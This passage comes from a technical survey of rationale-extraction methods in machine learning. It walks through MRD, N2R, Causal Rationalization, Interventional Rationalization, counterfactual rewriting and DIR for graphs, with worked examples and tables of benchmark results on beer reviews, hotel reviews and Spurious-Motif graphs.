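The results on palate are at least compatible with this, because MRD's lead over MCD shrinks from 10.4 points of F1 with about 10% of the words selected to 0.1 points with about 30%. But there could be other reasons, and the lead doesn't shrink this way on hotel reviews, where the aspects are less correlated.

Strong correlation also weakens MRD's signal. If taste and smell each matched the brand's reputation with probability 0.99 instead of 0.9, removing the smell comments would change little, because the taste comments would carry almost the same information. The discrepancy would fall from 0.33 to 0.05 bits. MRD would still rank smell above taste, but by a margin that noise in training could easily hide.

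### Three hard cases

The following worked cases and their conclusions do not appear in either paper. The calculations use the papers' definitions and assume a perfectly trained predictor.

**The text states the cause twice.** *Breaking Free from MMI* gives the example "The food is very delicious, and I like it very much". Suppose the two halves always agree and each matches the label with probability 0.9. Either half alone gives an MCD loss of zero, so adding the other can't lower it. If both halves are direct causes, the rationale should contain both according to the theorem, but the loss is the same when one is missing.

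MRD has the opposite problem. Removing one half leaves the other, which predicts the label just as well, so the discrepancy is zero, as it is for noise. It rises to 0.53 bits only when both halves are removed. An extractor with room for one half therefore gains nothing by selecting either, and one with more room gains only if it selects both. Sampling masks at random helps a little, because some masks remove both. But if the extractor selects each half independently with probability 0.1, the gain from selecting one of them slightly more often is only a tenth of what it would be if the cause appeared only once in the review.

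In the three-feature example of Chang and colleagues, the label is the smell score, which causes one of the features, the verdict. All three features predict the score equally well.

| Selected text | MCD loss | MRD discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Smell sentence | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Verdict | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Palate sentence | 0.21 | 0 |
| Smell sentence and verdict | 0 | 0.21 |
| Smell and palate sentences | 0.13 | 0.21 |
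| Verdict and palate sentence | 0.13 | 0.21 |

When only one feature can be selected, MCD ties all three, as MMI does. MRD does better because it excludes the palate sentence, but it still ties the smell sentence, which is the cause, with the verdict, which is an effect. When two features can be selected, MCD selects the smell sentence and the verdict, while MRD ties all three pairs, including the one without the smell sentence. If the verdict matched the score with probability 0.95, both MCD and MRD would choose it over the smell sentence when only one feature could be selected.

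Liu and colleagues correctly point out that half of their theorem still holds when labels have effects in the input. If Z separates the complement from the label, Z still contains all the label's direct causes. But Z must then also contain the label's direct effects, because a direct arrow can't be blocked, whether it points into the label or out of it. For example, if a restaurant review includes the sentence "I only gave them one star", its rationale would need to include that sentence.

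If the extractor selects the whole review, Z equals X and the MCD loss is zero, its minimum. The complement is empty, so MRD's discrepancy reaches its maximum, which is all the information the review has about the label. The whole review is therefore an optimal rationale under both criteria, and only the length penalty stops the extractor from selecting it. Both papers rely on this penalty to keep rationales compact.

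The preset length keeps the rationale readable, but it also affects which text is selected. The penalty applies when the share of selected words is below the preset level as well as when it is above. If the level is 20% and the aroma passage makes up 10% of a review, the extractor has to select another 10%. Under MCD, any other text can fill that share once the aroma passage is selected, but under MRD the best choice is whatever else predicts the label, which in a beer review is likely to be praise or criticism of another aspect.

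### What predicts the label after MRD training

MRD's published objective trains the predictor on the full review and the complement, but never on the rationale. Liu and colleagues report how well the rationales match human annotations but not prediction accuracy, and they don't specify what should predict the label at test time. There are three possibilities, and each affects the exclusion guarantee differently.

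- **The trained predictor reads the full review.** It has practised this task, so it should be accurate. But every word can now affect the prediction, and the exclusion guarantee is gone. The rationale becomes a separate claim about which words matter, much like an explanation produced for an ordinary classifier.
- **The trained predictor reads the rationale.** Unselected words can't reach it, so the guarantee holds. However, the predictor has never been trained on short passages without their surroundings, and its predictions may be poor.
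- **A new predictor learns from the rationales.** One would freeze the extractor, run it on the training reviews, and train a second predictor on its selections. This restores the guarantee, and the new predictor has the right kind of training data.

The MRD paper's introduction describes rationalization as extracting rationales and then training a predictor on them, and an appendix suggests using extracted rationales to fine-tune large language models. Both passages best fit the third option, under which MRD is a method for selecting text, and a complete rationale model needs a further training stage that the published objective leaves out.

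The third option may also reduce the risk of codes, though the paper doesn't make this argument. MRD never rewards its extractor for helping a predictor that reads the rationale, so the extractor has no direct incentive to encode the label there. The guarantee would still have its usual gap, because the choice of words can reveal something about the label by accident.

### Selecting what the network can use

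The 2025 follow-up, *Breaking Free from MMI*, starts from the problem of a repeated cause. For a rationale with two parts,

I(Y; R₁, R₂) = I(Y; R₁) + I(Y; R₂ | R₁).

If R₂ largely repeats R₁, the last term is small, so an MMI extractor that has found R₁ gains little by adding R₂. Liu and colleagues tested this on a trained RNP model by taking the passages that people had marked in beer and hotel reviews and replacing some of the words with random words from the rest of the same review. On aroma, once more than about 60% of the words were original, accuracy and cross-entropy improved only slowly as that share rose.

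They therefore replaced the extractor's goal with a measure of how strongly the network responds to a rationale. The predictor's encoder turns the rationale into a list of numbers, Enc(Z), and the measure is the length, or norm, of that list as a vector. The method, called N2R (norm to rationale), has these objectives:

predictor: minimize CE(Y, predictor(Z)),

extractor: minimize −log ‖Enc(Z)‖ + Ω(M).

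The idea comes from research on how networks respond to unfamiliar inputs. Training tends to give a network's weight matrices a low rank, so that they respond to some directions of input and barely to others. In the paper's example, a layer's weight matrix has the rows (1, 1, 1), (0, 1, 1), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0). The input (1, 0, 0, 0) produces the output (1, 1, 1), with norm √3, and the input (0, 0, 0, 1) produces only zeros. If training has adapted the network to aroma phrases, they should produce outputs with a larger norm than irrelevant words do.

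In the word-replacement test, the norm kept rising as the share of genuine words grew, and it rose faster towards the end. *Breaking Free from MMI* also derives a proportional increase for a single layer, but it assumes, unrealistically, that useful information is spread evenly over the input's dimensions. The loss uses the logarithm of the norm, which brings back some of the diminishing returns. If the increase is proportional, going from 40% to 60% genuine words lowers the loss by 0.41, and going from 80% to 100% lowers it by 0.22. Selecting a second statement of the same cause still brings a clear gain, whereas MMI and MCD give no gain if the second statement exactly repeats the first.

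N2R raised RNP's F1 from 66.5 to 72.7 on beer appearance and from 35.6 to 39.8 on hotel cleanliness, averaged over five runs. When the extractor also minimized the cross-entropy, the scores rose to 75.2 and 40.4. Liu and colleagues attribute this to cross-entropy giving the stronger signal early in training, when the rationale is mostly noise, and the norm giving the stronger signal later. N2R's predictor learns and predicts from the rationale alone, so the exclusion guarantee holds.

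But the norm reflects what the network has learned to use, whether or not it causes the label. If the extractor starts on palate sentences, the predictor adapts to them and their norm should rise. This further rewards the extractor for selecting them, the same feedback loop that causes interlocking in RNP. A sentence such as "I only gave them one star" should also have a high norm, because it is very useful for prediction. These are inferences from the objective, and the beer experiments don't test them, since their training sets match the decorrelated reviews in size. The most relevant evidence is a supplementary experiment with photographs of water birds and land birds. In one example, RNP selected a large area of water and only a small part of the bird, while N2R selected the whole bird. N2R's average F1 against the birds' outlines was 49.1, compared with 35.0 for RNP. This is encouraging,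 but the objective would not have stopped N2R from selecting the water if the predictor had learned to rely on it.

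## Necessity, sufficiency and intervention in text

The criteria described so far compare probabilities in the data as they stand. A more direct way to find a cause is to change something and see whether the label changes too. With a beer review, researchers could change three different things:

- **The world.** A brewer could use different hops and ask the same people to rate the beer again. A new score would show that the hops affect the score.
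- **The text.** An editor could rewrite the aroma sentence and ask a reader to score the edited review. A new score would show that the sentence affects the reader's judgement.
- **The model's input.** A program could delete the aroma sentence before the predictor receives it. A new prediction would show only that the predictor used the sentence.

The methods in this section delete words from a model's input, calculate the effect of an intervention from existing data, or edit reviews and assume the new labels. None of them intervenes in the real world or asks a person to score an edited text.

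### Sufficient and necessary words

Judea Pearl defined three probabilities for a possible cause and its effect. In this example, the cause is a word in a review and the effect is a good aroma label. W is 1 if the review contains the word, and Y is 1 if the label is good. Y₁ is the label the review would get with the word, and Y₀ is the label it would get without it.

- The **probability of sufficiency**, PS = P(Y₁ = 1 | W = 0, Y = 0), is the chance that adding the word would make the label good, among reviews that have neither the word nor a good label.
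- The **probability of necessity**, PN = P(Y₀ = 0 | W = 1, Y = 1), is the chance that removing the word would make the label bad, among reviews that have both.
- The **probability of necessity and sufficiency**, PNS = P(Y₁ = 1, Y₀ = 0), is the share of all reviews whose label would be good with the word and bad without it.

Suppose that 20% of reviews contain "heavenly" and 80% contain "lovely", independently of each other, and that a reader marks the aroma as good if either word appears. A review with a bad label contains neither word, so adding "heavenly" always makes the label good, and the word's probability of sufficiency (PS) is 1. Removing "heavenly" from a review that contains it changes the label only if "lovely" is missing, which is true of 20% of such reviews, so its probability of necessity (PN) is 0.2.

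Now suppose the reader marks the aroma as good only if the review contains both "aroma" and "heavenly", which again occur independently. Removing "aroma" from a review labeled good always changes the label, so PN is 1 and "aroma" is necessary. Adding "aroma" to a review that lacks it makes the label good only in the 20% of cases where "heavenly" is present, so PS is 0.2 and "aroma" is not sufficient.

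PNS is 0.2 in both examples. A word has a high PNS only if it is both necessary and sufficient for most reviews, but we can't tell from a low PNS which of the two is missing.

### Deleting one word at a time

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy Explanation*, use these probabilities to select rationales. Their method, Causal Rationalization, assumes that a reader labels a review in two stages. The reader first marks the important words, which gives a mask M, and then assigns the label from the marked words alone. The text X stays fixed, and the intervention changes the mask. For a mask m and a label y, the definitions become

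PS = P(Y(m) = y | M ≠ m, Y ≠ y, X = x),

PN = P(Y(other mask) ≠ y | M = m, Y = y, X = x),

PNS = P(Y(m) = y, Y(other mask) ≠ y | X = x),

where Y(m) is the label the reader would give after marking the words in m.

"Other mask" could mean many things. Dropping one or more words from a nine-word rationale can be done in 2⁹ − 1 = 511 ways. Zhang and colleagues therefore define a conditional version, CPNS, for one selected word j at a time:

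CPNSⱼ = P(Y(j kept) = y, Y(j dropped) ≠ y | X = x),

with the rest of the mask unchanged. The score of a whole rationale is the geometric mean of its words' scores.

No one can observe the same reader's label both with and without a word, so estimating CPNS from data takes three assumptions:

- **Consistency.** If the reader's mask was m, the recorded label is the one that setting the mask to m would have produced.
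- **Ignorability.** Given the text, the choice of mask is independent of the labels that different masks would produce. Nothing outside the text may influence both.
- **Monotonicity.** Keeping the word never turns a correct label into a wrong one.

Under all three, CPNSⱼ equals the difference between two ordinary probabilities:

P(Y = y | j kept) − P(Y = y | j dropped),

where both also depend on the text and the rest of the mask. Monotonicity often fails during training. If a rationale for a bad aroma label includes "great" from a sentence about colour, keeping that word can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. Without monotonicity the difference is still a lower bound. The cases that are correct with the word consist of those that are also correct without it, which can't outnumber all the cases correct without it, and those in which the word makes the difference. If the label is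 correct with probability 0.9 with the word and 0.6 without it, the word must make the difference in at least 30% of cases. It can do so in at most 40%, since the label is wrong without the word only that often.

Causal Rationalization adds this bound, set to zero if the difference is negative, to the usual training objective:

minimize CE(Y, predictor(M ⊙ X)) + λ · (length penalty) − μ · average of log(boundⱼ + 1).

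To test a word, the program flips its entry in the mask, runs the predictor again and compares the two predictions. Testing every selected word in a 90-word review with 10% of its words selected would take nine extra predictions. To save time, Zhang and colleagues test a random set of selected words equal to about 5% of the review's length, which is four or five words here. They also removed beer reviews of more than 120 words, and they say the method's main limitation is the computation it needs for long texts.

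They added 1 inside the logarithm to avoid taking the log of zero. The value of this constant affects the optimization, although they say it doesn't. Under the geometric mean, a single useless word reduces the rationale's score to zero. With the added 1, a rationale whose two words have bounds of 0.8 and 0 gets an average log of 0.29, which beats the 0.26 of a rationale with two bounds of 0.3. Training can therefore tolerate a useless word in a rationale that also contains a very useful one.

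### What the deletion test can establish

The assumptions concern the reader's mental mask, which the dataset doesn't contain. Training uses the extractor's mask in place of the reader's mask, and the predictor's output in place of the reader's label. This breaks consistency, because even if the extractor selects the palate sentence, the recorded label is still the one the reader chose after reading about the aroma.

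In practice, Causal Rationalization intervenes only on the model's input. It supports the claim that a selected word changes the predictor's output, given the other selected words. This is useful for checking faithfulness, but it doesn't show that the word influenced the person who assigned the label.

A spurious feature can also pass the test. In the three-feature example of Chang and colleagues, each feature alone predicts the score with probability 0.9, compared with 0.5 for an empty rationale. All three therefore have a bound of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and the causal term doesn't favor any of them. It does penalize redundancy. If two selected phrases always agree, deleting either one leaves the prediction unchanged, so both get a bound of zero.

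Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with a simulation in which two correlated features, X₁ and X₂, determine the label and a third is a noisy copy of X₁. The set containing only the two causes had the highest average bound, with or without a shift in the test data. Accuracy alone would also favour this pair over any other, because the noisy copy adds no information about the label once X₁ is known. On unshifted data, however, the set of all three features was as accurate as the pair, and the bound still ranked the pair higher.

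Their main test of spurious features plants a comma or full stop at the start of the beer reviews used for training and validation. The mark matches the label 80% of the time, and the test reviews have no planted marks. The table gives percentages averaged over five runs. VIB has the same length penalty as Causal Rationalization but no causal term, and FR shares one encoder between extractor and predictor. "Mark" is the share of planted marks that the model selected in the validation data.

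| Model | Aroma accuracy | Aroma F1 | Aroma mark | Palate accuracy | Palate F1 | Palate mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | 79.0 | 18.4 | 97.4 | 72.0 | 18.6 | 55.7 |
| VIB | 80.2 | 20.1 | 97.6 | 75.2 | 21.6 | 23.2 |
| InvRat | 84.0 | 27.9 | 40.3 | 76.5 | 22.5 | 7.2 |
| FR | 84.5 | 27.0 | 41.2 | 76.2 | 21.7 | 11.6 |
| FR, half the training | 78.0 | 39.0 | – | 76.3 | 32.6 | – |
| Causal Rationalization | 85.0 | 37.8 | 37.9 | 73.0 | 23.8 | 3.0 |

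The comparison with VIB suggests that the causal term helps a great deal, but the aroma model still selected more than a third of the planted marks. This was only slightly fewer than InvRat, whose environments were not designed to expose the marks. FR did much better when trained for half as many epochs. Its F1 was then higher than Causal Rationalization's on both aspects, though its accuracy on aroma fell by 6.5 points.

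FR's results are further evidence that the bound doesn't measure spuriousness. FR had the lowest estimated CPNS of the models compared on ordinary beer reviews, but when spurious marks were planted, it selected far fewer of them than RNP or VIB. Zhang and colleagues suggest that FR selects words more cautiously and so misses some necessary ones.

On reviews without planted marks, the causal term raised VIB's F1 by 1.2 points for appearance, 8.9 for aroma and 2.9 for palate. On hotel reviews, where the task was to predict the location rating, F1 rose from 35.3 to 36.9.

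Zhang and colleagues also used insurance records to identify patients with geographic atrophy, a disease that damages the retina. The dataset had 10,000 patients with the diagnosis and 30,000 without, each with 100 to 150 medical codes from the previous two years. They compared models by AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients with the disease above those without it, with 50 being chance. Causal Rationalization scored 84.3, RNP 83.3 and FR 84.2. These differences are about as large as the variation between runs.

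These records have no expert annotations, so the evidence about the rationales consists of examples. For one patient, the method selected codes for a visual field defect, an irregular heartbeat and type 1 diabetes, which Zhang and colleagues describe as risk factors for the disease. It also selected a code for pain in the right hip. Deleting the diabetes code shows how the prediction depends on that code, but not whether the patient would have kept a healthy retina without diabetes.

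### Adjusting for a common cause

Sometimes researchers can calculate the effect of an intervention without carrying it out. Pearl's notation P(Y | do(X = x)) means the distribution of Y if someone set X to x, whatever would normally have produced it. A *confounder* is a common cause of X and Y. It creates a *backdoor path*, a path between X and Y that starts with an arrow into X. If a set of observed variables C blocks every backdoor path and contains no effects of X, the backdoor adjustment gives

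P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_c P(Y | X = x, C = c) · P(C = c).

*Practically Effective Adjustment Variable Selection in Causal Inference* (2025) uses this formula to define the effect of a medicine as the difference between setting treatment to 1 and setting it to 0. The formula weights each group by P(C = c), its share of the whole population, whereas ordinary conditioning would weight it by its share of the people who took the medicine.

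In the earlier example of taste and smell comments, favourable taste comments predicted a good smell label with probability 0.756, but only because brand reputation influenced both kinds of comment. With a reputable brand, the label is good with probability 0.82 whatever the taste comments say, and with any other brand with probability 0.18. The two kinds of brand are equally common, so

P(Y = 1 | do(T = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.5.

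Rewriting the taste comments would therefore have no effect on the smell label. But the calculation requires knowing the brand's reputation for every review. *Chest X-ray Image Classification* (2023), which applies the same formula to medical images, states that researchers must be able to observe the confounder and divide the data by it.

Adjusting for a noisy substitute for the brand's reputation removes only part of the correlation. Suppose each review carries a badge that matches the reputation 90% of the time and has no other connection to the comments or the label. Adjusting for the badge gives 0.656, which is closer to 0.5 than the original 0.756 but still makes it look as if praising the taste improves the smell label.

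### Interventional Rationalization

*Interventional Rationalization* (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies the backdoor adjustment to rationale models. Its motivating example is a Chinese criminal case in which a defendant punched someone during a quarrel, the victim fell and died, and the correct charge was manslaughter. Intentional homicide is the more common charge and often appears with words about violence and death. A model can therefore predict intentional homicide from those words and miss the passages that point to manslaughter.

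They attribute such errors to a confounder that they call the context prior. In their causal graph, it influences which words appear in the text X, which words the extractor selects as the rationale R, and the label Y. This creates two backdoor paths:

X ← context prior → R,

R ← context prior → Y.

They argue that the second path arises because the preset length can force the extractor to select too much. In a review that says a beer "smells great and tastes terrific", a model required to select half the words may select both phrases, even though only the first explains the aroma label.

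Yue and colleagues can't observe the context prior, so they approximate it with the set of possible labels. They represent each label i by a vector cᵢ and use the label's share of the training data as P(cᵢ).

1. An encoder turns the word into a vector f(xⱼ).
2. The model compares this vector with each label vector, which gives similarity weights λᵢ that sum to one.
3. It adds up the label vectors, each multiplied by its similarity weight and by its label's frequency.
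4. It computes the probability of selecting the word from the encoded word and this sum:

P(mⱼ | do(X)) ≈ softmax(W₁ f(xⱼ) + W₂ Σᵢ λᵢ cᵢ P(cᵢ)).

W₁ and W₂ are learned weights, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The exact formula would average the probabilities calculated for each label. Moving the sum inside the softmax is a further approximation that requires only one calculation. The predictor uses a similar formula with the whole rationale in place of a single word.

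In the d-separation paper, Liu and colleagues object that confounders "are usually not observable in the dataset" and so are extremely hard to measure. Yue and colleagues partly concede this. They describe the labels as partially observed effects of the confounder and acknowledge that their approach fails when the label is a continuous rating. The badge example shows why adjusting for an effect of a confounder isn't generally enough.

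A stronger objection follows from the formula itself. If the confounder really were the label, the exact adjustment for the predictor would be

P(Y = 1 | do(R)) = 1 × P(Y = 1) + 0 × P(Y = 0) = P(Y = 1),

because anyone who already knows the label learns nothing more from the rationale. Every review would get the same prediction. Interventional Rationalization avoids this because its label vectors don't reveal the true label of the current review. The model calculates their weights from the text, so they work as extra features. There is also a problem with the path from text to rationale. A trained extractor computes its selection from the text alone, apart from random sampling, so setting the text to certain words gives the same selection as observing those words. No confounding is left for the adjustment to remove.

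The method therefore calculates the result of a hypothetical intervention on the text or the rationale, without intervening on the world or the text itself. Causal Rationalization, by contrast, deletes words to test their effect. The calculation would support a claim about what causes the label if the graph were correct and the confounder were observed. As it stands, the experiments support only the claim that combining text with label information improves selection.

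On correlated beer reviews, Interventional Rationalization's F1, averaged over three rationale lengths, was higher than InvRat's by 10.5 points for appearance, 14.0 for aroma and 1.4 for palate. DARE uses the unselected words to guide the extractor and makes no backdoor adjustment. With about 10% of the words selected, Interventional Rationalization's F1 was higher than DARE's by 3.3, 3.6 and 1.8 points on the same three aspects.

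Positive labels are far more common than negative ones in this data, so Yue and colleagues checked whether the method just favoured the majority label. They scored positive and negative appearance reviews separately. The model still did fairly well on the negative ones, but the annotated test set has only 14 of those, against 955 positive ones. They also found that the true label frequencies worked better than equal weights. They take this as support for the adjustment, but features that contain accurate label frequencies could help for other reasons.

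The legal results fit this simpler explanation. On a dataset of 134,739 criminal cases, Interventional Rationalization predicted the charge correctly 89.4% of the time, compared with 85.1% for RNP and 85.4% for InvRat. NeurJudge, a specialized legal model that uses the full text, reached 89.9%. Yue and colleagues point out that NeurJudge also combines the text with label vectors, and that its formula resembles theirs without the label frequencies. NeurJudge therefore did slightly better without the label frequencies that make the formula a backdoor adjustment, although it also uses connections between charges, law articles and penalties that their model doesn't.

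### Rewriting the rationale and flipping the label

Another approach keeps the MMI criterion and changes the training data. In *Making a (Counterfactual) Difference One Rationale at a Time*, Plyler, Green and Chi (2022) rewrite the rationale so that the rest of the review no longer predicts the label. Their procedure has four steps.

1. Train an ordinary rationale model by MMI.
2. Train two language models to fill in the selected words, one for positive reviews and one for negative reviews. Each learns to write text that the rationale model assigns to the desired class and that a second network can't distinguish from real reviews.
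3. For each training review, replace the rationale with text of the opposite class, keep every other word, and flip the label.
4. Train a new rationale model on the original and rewritten reviews together.

For example, "This beer smells great. It tastes terrific." is labeled good for smell, and the rewritten version, "This beer smells awful. It tastes terrific.", is labeled bad. "Tastes terrific" now appears once with each label, so it carries no information about smell, while the smell phrase is as informative as before.

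This works perfectly only if the first extractor always selects the smell phrase. If it selects the taste phrase, the procedure rewrites the taste, flips the smell label and leaves "smells great" paired with a bad label. Plyler and colleagues calculate the effect of such errors. If α is the share of reviews with the wrong selection, then in the combined data

P(Y | smell) = α · P(Y) + (1 − α) · (original P(Y | smell)),

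P(Y | taste) = (1 − α) · P(Y) + α · (original P(Y | taste)).

Suppose the two labels are equally common and each phrase originally predicts the label with probability 0.75. At an error rate of 20%, the smell phrase predicts the label with probability 0.70 and the taste phrase with probability 0.55. At 60%, the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.65, so the procedure has made things worse. It breaks even at an error rate of 50%.

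Plyler and colleagues count their method as successful if the spurious text loses more information than the causal text. By that measure, they are right that the method can tolerate more errors when the spurious text is the more informative of the two. But the spurious text can lose more information and still remain more informative. For example, if taste (spurious) originally predicts the label with probability 0.9 and smell (causal) with 0.75, an error rate of 50% reduces the information in taste from 0.53 to 0.12 bits and the information in smell from 0.19 to 0.05 bits, so the new extractor would still select taste. An MMI extractor is also likely to make many errors when the spurious text is more informative.

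They tested the method on beer reviews from RateBeer and on hotel reviews, and measured the precision of the rationales against human annotations. As a control, they generated new rationales without changing the class or the label. The table gives average precision in per cent.

| Dataset | Original data | Rewritten, same label | Rewritten, flipped label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel location | 26.1 | 31.4 | 39.8 |
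| Correlated appearance | 56.3 | 41.0 | 67.8 |
| Correlated smell | 45.4 | 41.7 | 61.8 |
| Correlated palate | 35.0 | 32.4 | 41.2 |
| Decorrelated appearance | 86.9 | 82.0 | 82.8 |
| Decorrelated smell | 79.7 | 83.6 | 86.7 |
| Decorrelated palate | 46.4 | 66.0 | 67.8 |

On the correlated reviews, only the version with flipped labels outperformed the original data, so the gain didn't come just from having more text. On decorrelated palate reviews, most of the gain appeared without flipping the label. Results varied widely between runs, partly because some models learned almost nothing. Replacing words with dictionary antonyms usually did much worse, with a precision of 11.7% on correlated smell reviews.

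This method intervenes on the text, but no reader scores the result. The flipped label is an assumption based on the first model's selection and the language model's writing. Because the training data are built on the assumption that the selected passage causes the label, the experiment can't independently confirm it. The method can show that a model trained under this assumption selects words that people also mark.

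Plyler and colleagues suggested repeating the procedure because a better extractor makes fewer errors in the next round. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) develops an iterative version that creates counterfactuals by shuffling rationales between documents.

### Finding shortcuts with human annotations

Plyler and colleagues rely on a model to find the right passage, whereas Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Faithful Explanations*, use human annotations to find the wrong ones, which they call shortcuts. People had marked the rationales in a quarter of the training texts. The researchers trained an ordinary rationale model, ran it on the annotated texts, and classed as a shortcut any run of three or more words that the model had selected but people hadn't marked. One shortcut, in a negative film review, was a passage saying that the film "received a lukewarm response"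 on review sites.

They use the shortcuts in two ways. One version of the method trains the predictor to give every label equal probability when its input is a shortcut. Liu and colleagues' A2I, described earlier, sets the same target for its attacker's selections. The other version also trains a network that reads the full text and imitates the internal representation of the shortcuts in it. This lets the method estimate the representation of shortcuts in unannotated texts and train the predictor to ignore them.

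Researchers can replace each shortcut with random words, or with words of similar meaning from another text, while keeping the label. Plyler and colleagues instead change the supposed cause and flip the label. Both methods weaken the correlation between shortcut and label.

Training the predictor to ignore a passage changes only the model's input. Replacing the passage intervenes on the text, but the label is again assumed. The annotators provide all the evidence that a passage is not a cause, so if they overlooked a real reason, the method treats it as a shortcut. It is also debatable whether the film's poor reception is spurious. Yue and colleagues argue that other people's reviews don't influence a viewer's judgement, but a reviewer who had read them might well have been influenced. Settling this would require an experiment on reviewers.

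The method helped most clearly on unfamiliar data. Yue and colleagues trained models on film reviews by ordinary viewers and tested them on SST-2, a set of short reviews by critics. The table gives classification F1 in per cent and includes the version that trains on shortcuts directly.

| Training | Original words | With similar-word replacement |
|---|---|---|
| No human rationales | 45.3 | 47.8 |
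| Human rationales for 25% of texts | 75.9 | 76.4 |
| Human rationales and shortcut training | 79.4 | 82.4 |

Most of the improvement came from the human rationales. Shortcut training added 3.5 points, and replacing words added another 3.0. On MultiRC, a set of reading-comprehension questions, replacing shortcuts with similar words instead reduced the F1 of the rationales from 56.2 to 42.7. Performance there peaked when about 15% of the texts had human rationales, so more annotations didn't always help.

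## Testing subgraphs by replacing the rest of the graph

Plyler and colleagues rewrote the passage a model had selected and flipped the label. Graph researchers usually keep the selected subgraph and its label instead, and replace the rest of the graph. If the subgraph determines the label, the prediction should stay the same.

In graph classification, a model assigns a label to a whole graph. For example, it might predict from a molecule's atoms and bonds whether the molecule stops HIV from replicating. Most such models are graph neural networks (GNNs), which give each node a vector and update it over several rounds using the vectors of neighbouring nodes. The GNN then combines all the node vectors into one vector for the graph and uses it to predict the label. The survey *Graph Data Augmentation for Graph Machine Learning* (2022) lists drug discovery, molecules and polymers among the common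 applications of rationale models for graphs.

In the standard toy example, each graph is a small motif attached to a larger base. The motif determines the label and may be a house (a square with a triangular roof, six edges), a cycle or a crane. The base may be a tree, a ladder or a wheel. If 90% of the houses in the training data are attached to a tree, a GNN can classify most of them by recognizing the tree. It will then fail on houses attached to wheels.

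### Discovering Invariant Rationales

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks*, assume that a graph consists of two separate parts, a causal part C that alone determines the label Y, and the rest, S. The two may be correlated because C influences S or because they have a common cause, but the theory excludes an influence of S on C. It follows that

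Y ⊥ S | C,

which is the condition that MCD later applied to text. *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) contrasts this case with one in which S still adds information about the label, but in a way that varies between environments. The closing verdict of a beer review would belong to the second case.

InvRat needs training data from several environments. DIR, by Wu and colleagues, creates its own environments through the intervention do(S = s), which gives every graph the same complement s. Each choice of s produces another environment.

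1. A GNN computes a vector for each node. The score of an edge is σ(zᵢ · zⱼ), where zᵢ and zⱼ are the vectors of its two nodes and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
2. The extractor keeps a preset share r of the edges, those with the highest scores, as the rationale. The remaining edges form the complement.
3. The complements of many graphs go into a bank.
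4. DIR pairs each rationale with complements from the bank. Every pair keeps the label of the graph that the rationale came from.
5. A second GNN encodes the rationale and the complement separately. One classifier computes a score for each class from the rationale, and another does so from the complement. The joint score for a class is (rationale's score) × σ(complement's score).
6. For each complement s, the risk Rₛ is the average loss over all the rationales paired with it. The extractor, the second GNN and the rationale's classifier minimize

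mean of Rₛ over s + λ · variance of Rₛ over s.

DIR trains the complement's classifier separately, on complements labeled with the labels of the graphs they came from. At test time DIR predicts from the rationale alone, so it keeps the exclusion guarantee. The usual limitation still applies, because the extractor takes the whole graph as input and the excluded part can therefore influence which subgraph is selected.

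### A worked swap

Suppose the complement's classifier, given a tree, predicts "house" with probability 0.9 and each of the other two classes with probability 0.05. If its three scores average zero, applying the sigmoid to them gives a factor of 0.87 for "house" and 0.28 for each of the others. A wheel, which usually comes with a crane, gives a factor of 0.28 for "house".

Suppose a graph has a house attached to a tree, and the rationale's classifier gives "house" a score of 6, or 20 if it is more confident, and the other classes 0. The table shows the loss for the label "house", first with the correct split and then with the two parts swapped. In the second case, the complement's classifier receives motifs, and we assume it recognizes them perfectly.

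| Rationale | Complement | Factor for "house" | Loss at score 6 | Loss at score 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | Tree (its own) | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| House | Wheel (swapped in) | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| Tree | House (its own) | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Tree | Crane (swapped in) | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

A more confident classifier makes the loss small for both complements when the split is right, but confidence doesn't help when the split is wrong, because the crane multiplies the score for "house" by zero. The mean and variance of the loss then stay high, which should push the extractor away from the tree.

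Wu and colleagues describe a further benefit, which is that training concentrates on the graphs that contradict the shortcut. The tree is already evidence for "house", so a house with a tree produces a small loss and barely changes the rationale's classifier. A house with a wheel produces a larger loss and changes the classifier more.

To pair a house with a wheel, DIR combines what the GNN has computed from each part instead of joining them into one graph. DIR therefore doesn't have to decide where to attach them, but it also doesn't train the GNN on the joined graph.

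The last row of the table shows a more serious problem. A real graph made of a tree and a crane would be labelled "crane", but DIR trains on this pair with the label "house". The swap is a valid intervention only if the extractor's current split is roughly right. Otherwise, the example is mislabelled, and DIR depends on the complement's classifier to correct the extractor. The early splits matter most, since Wu and colleagues found that the rationales changed a lot at the start of training and very little later.

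Their theory doesn't show that training will find the true causal part from a bad starting split. It shows only that a model using that part satisfies the DIR principle, and that the solution is unique if only one subset of the graph meets the assumptions. Uniqueness is also doubtful, because a rationale containing both the house and the tree predicts the label just as well with any complement. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that several subsets may qualify and would prefer the smallest, but finding it is NP-hard, so they fix the size instead. They also acknowledge that some graphs don't divide into two parts, for example when the spurious feature is the way several houses are connected to each other.

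### The Spurious-Motif benchmark

Wu and colleagues tested DIR on artificial graphs, using 9,000 for training, 3,000 for validation and 6,000 for testing. In the training data, each motif appears with its matching base with probability b, and with each of the other two bases with probability (1 − b)/2. In the test data, motifs and bases are paired at random, and many bases are much larger. Test graphs average 88.7 nodes, compared with 25.4 in training.

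The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over at least five runs. SAG Pool is a GNN that keeps the highest-scoring nodes and is trained only for accuracy. The last row gives DIR's precision, the share of its five top-scoring edges that belong to the motif.

| Model | Balanced | b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 42.99 | 39.69 | 38.93 | 33.61 |
| IRM | 42.26 | 41.30 | 40.16 | 35.12 |
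| SAG Pool | 45.23 | 43.82 | 40.45 | 33.60 |
| DIR without variance term | 45.87 | 43.81 | 42.69 | 37.12 |
| DIR | 47.03 | 45.50 | 43.36 | 39.87 |
| DIR's precision | 0.257 | 0.255 | 0.247 | 0.192 |

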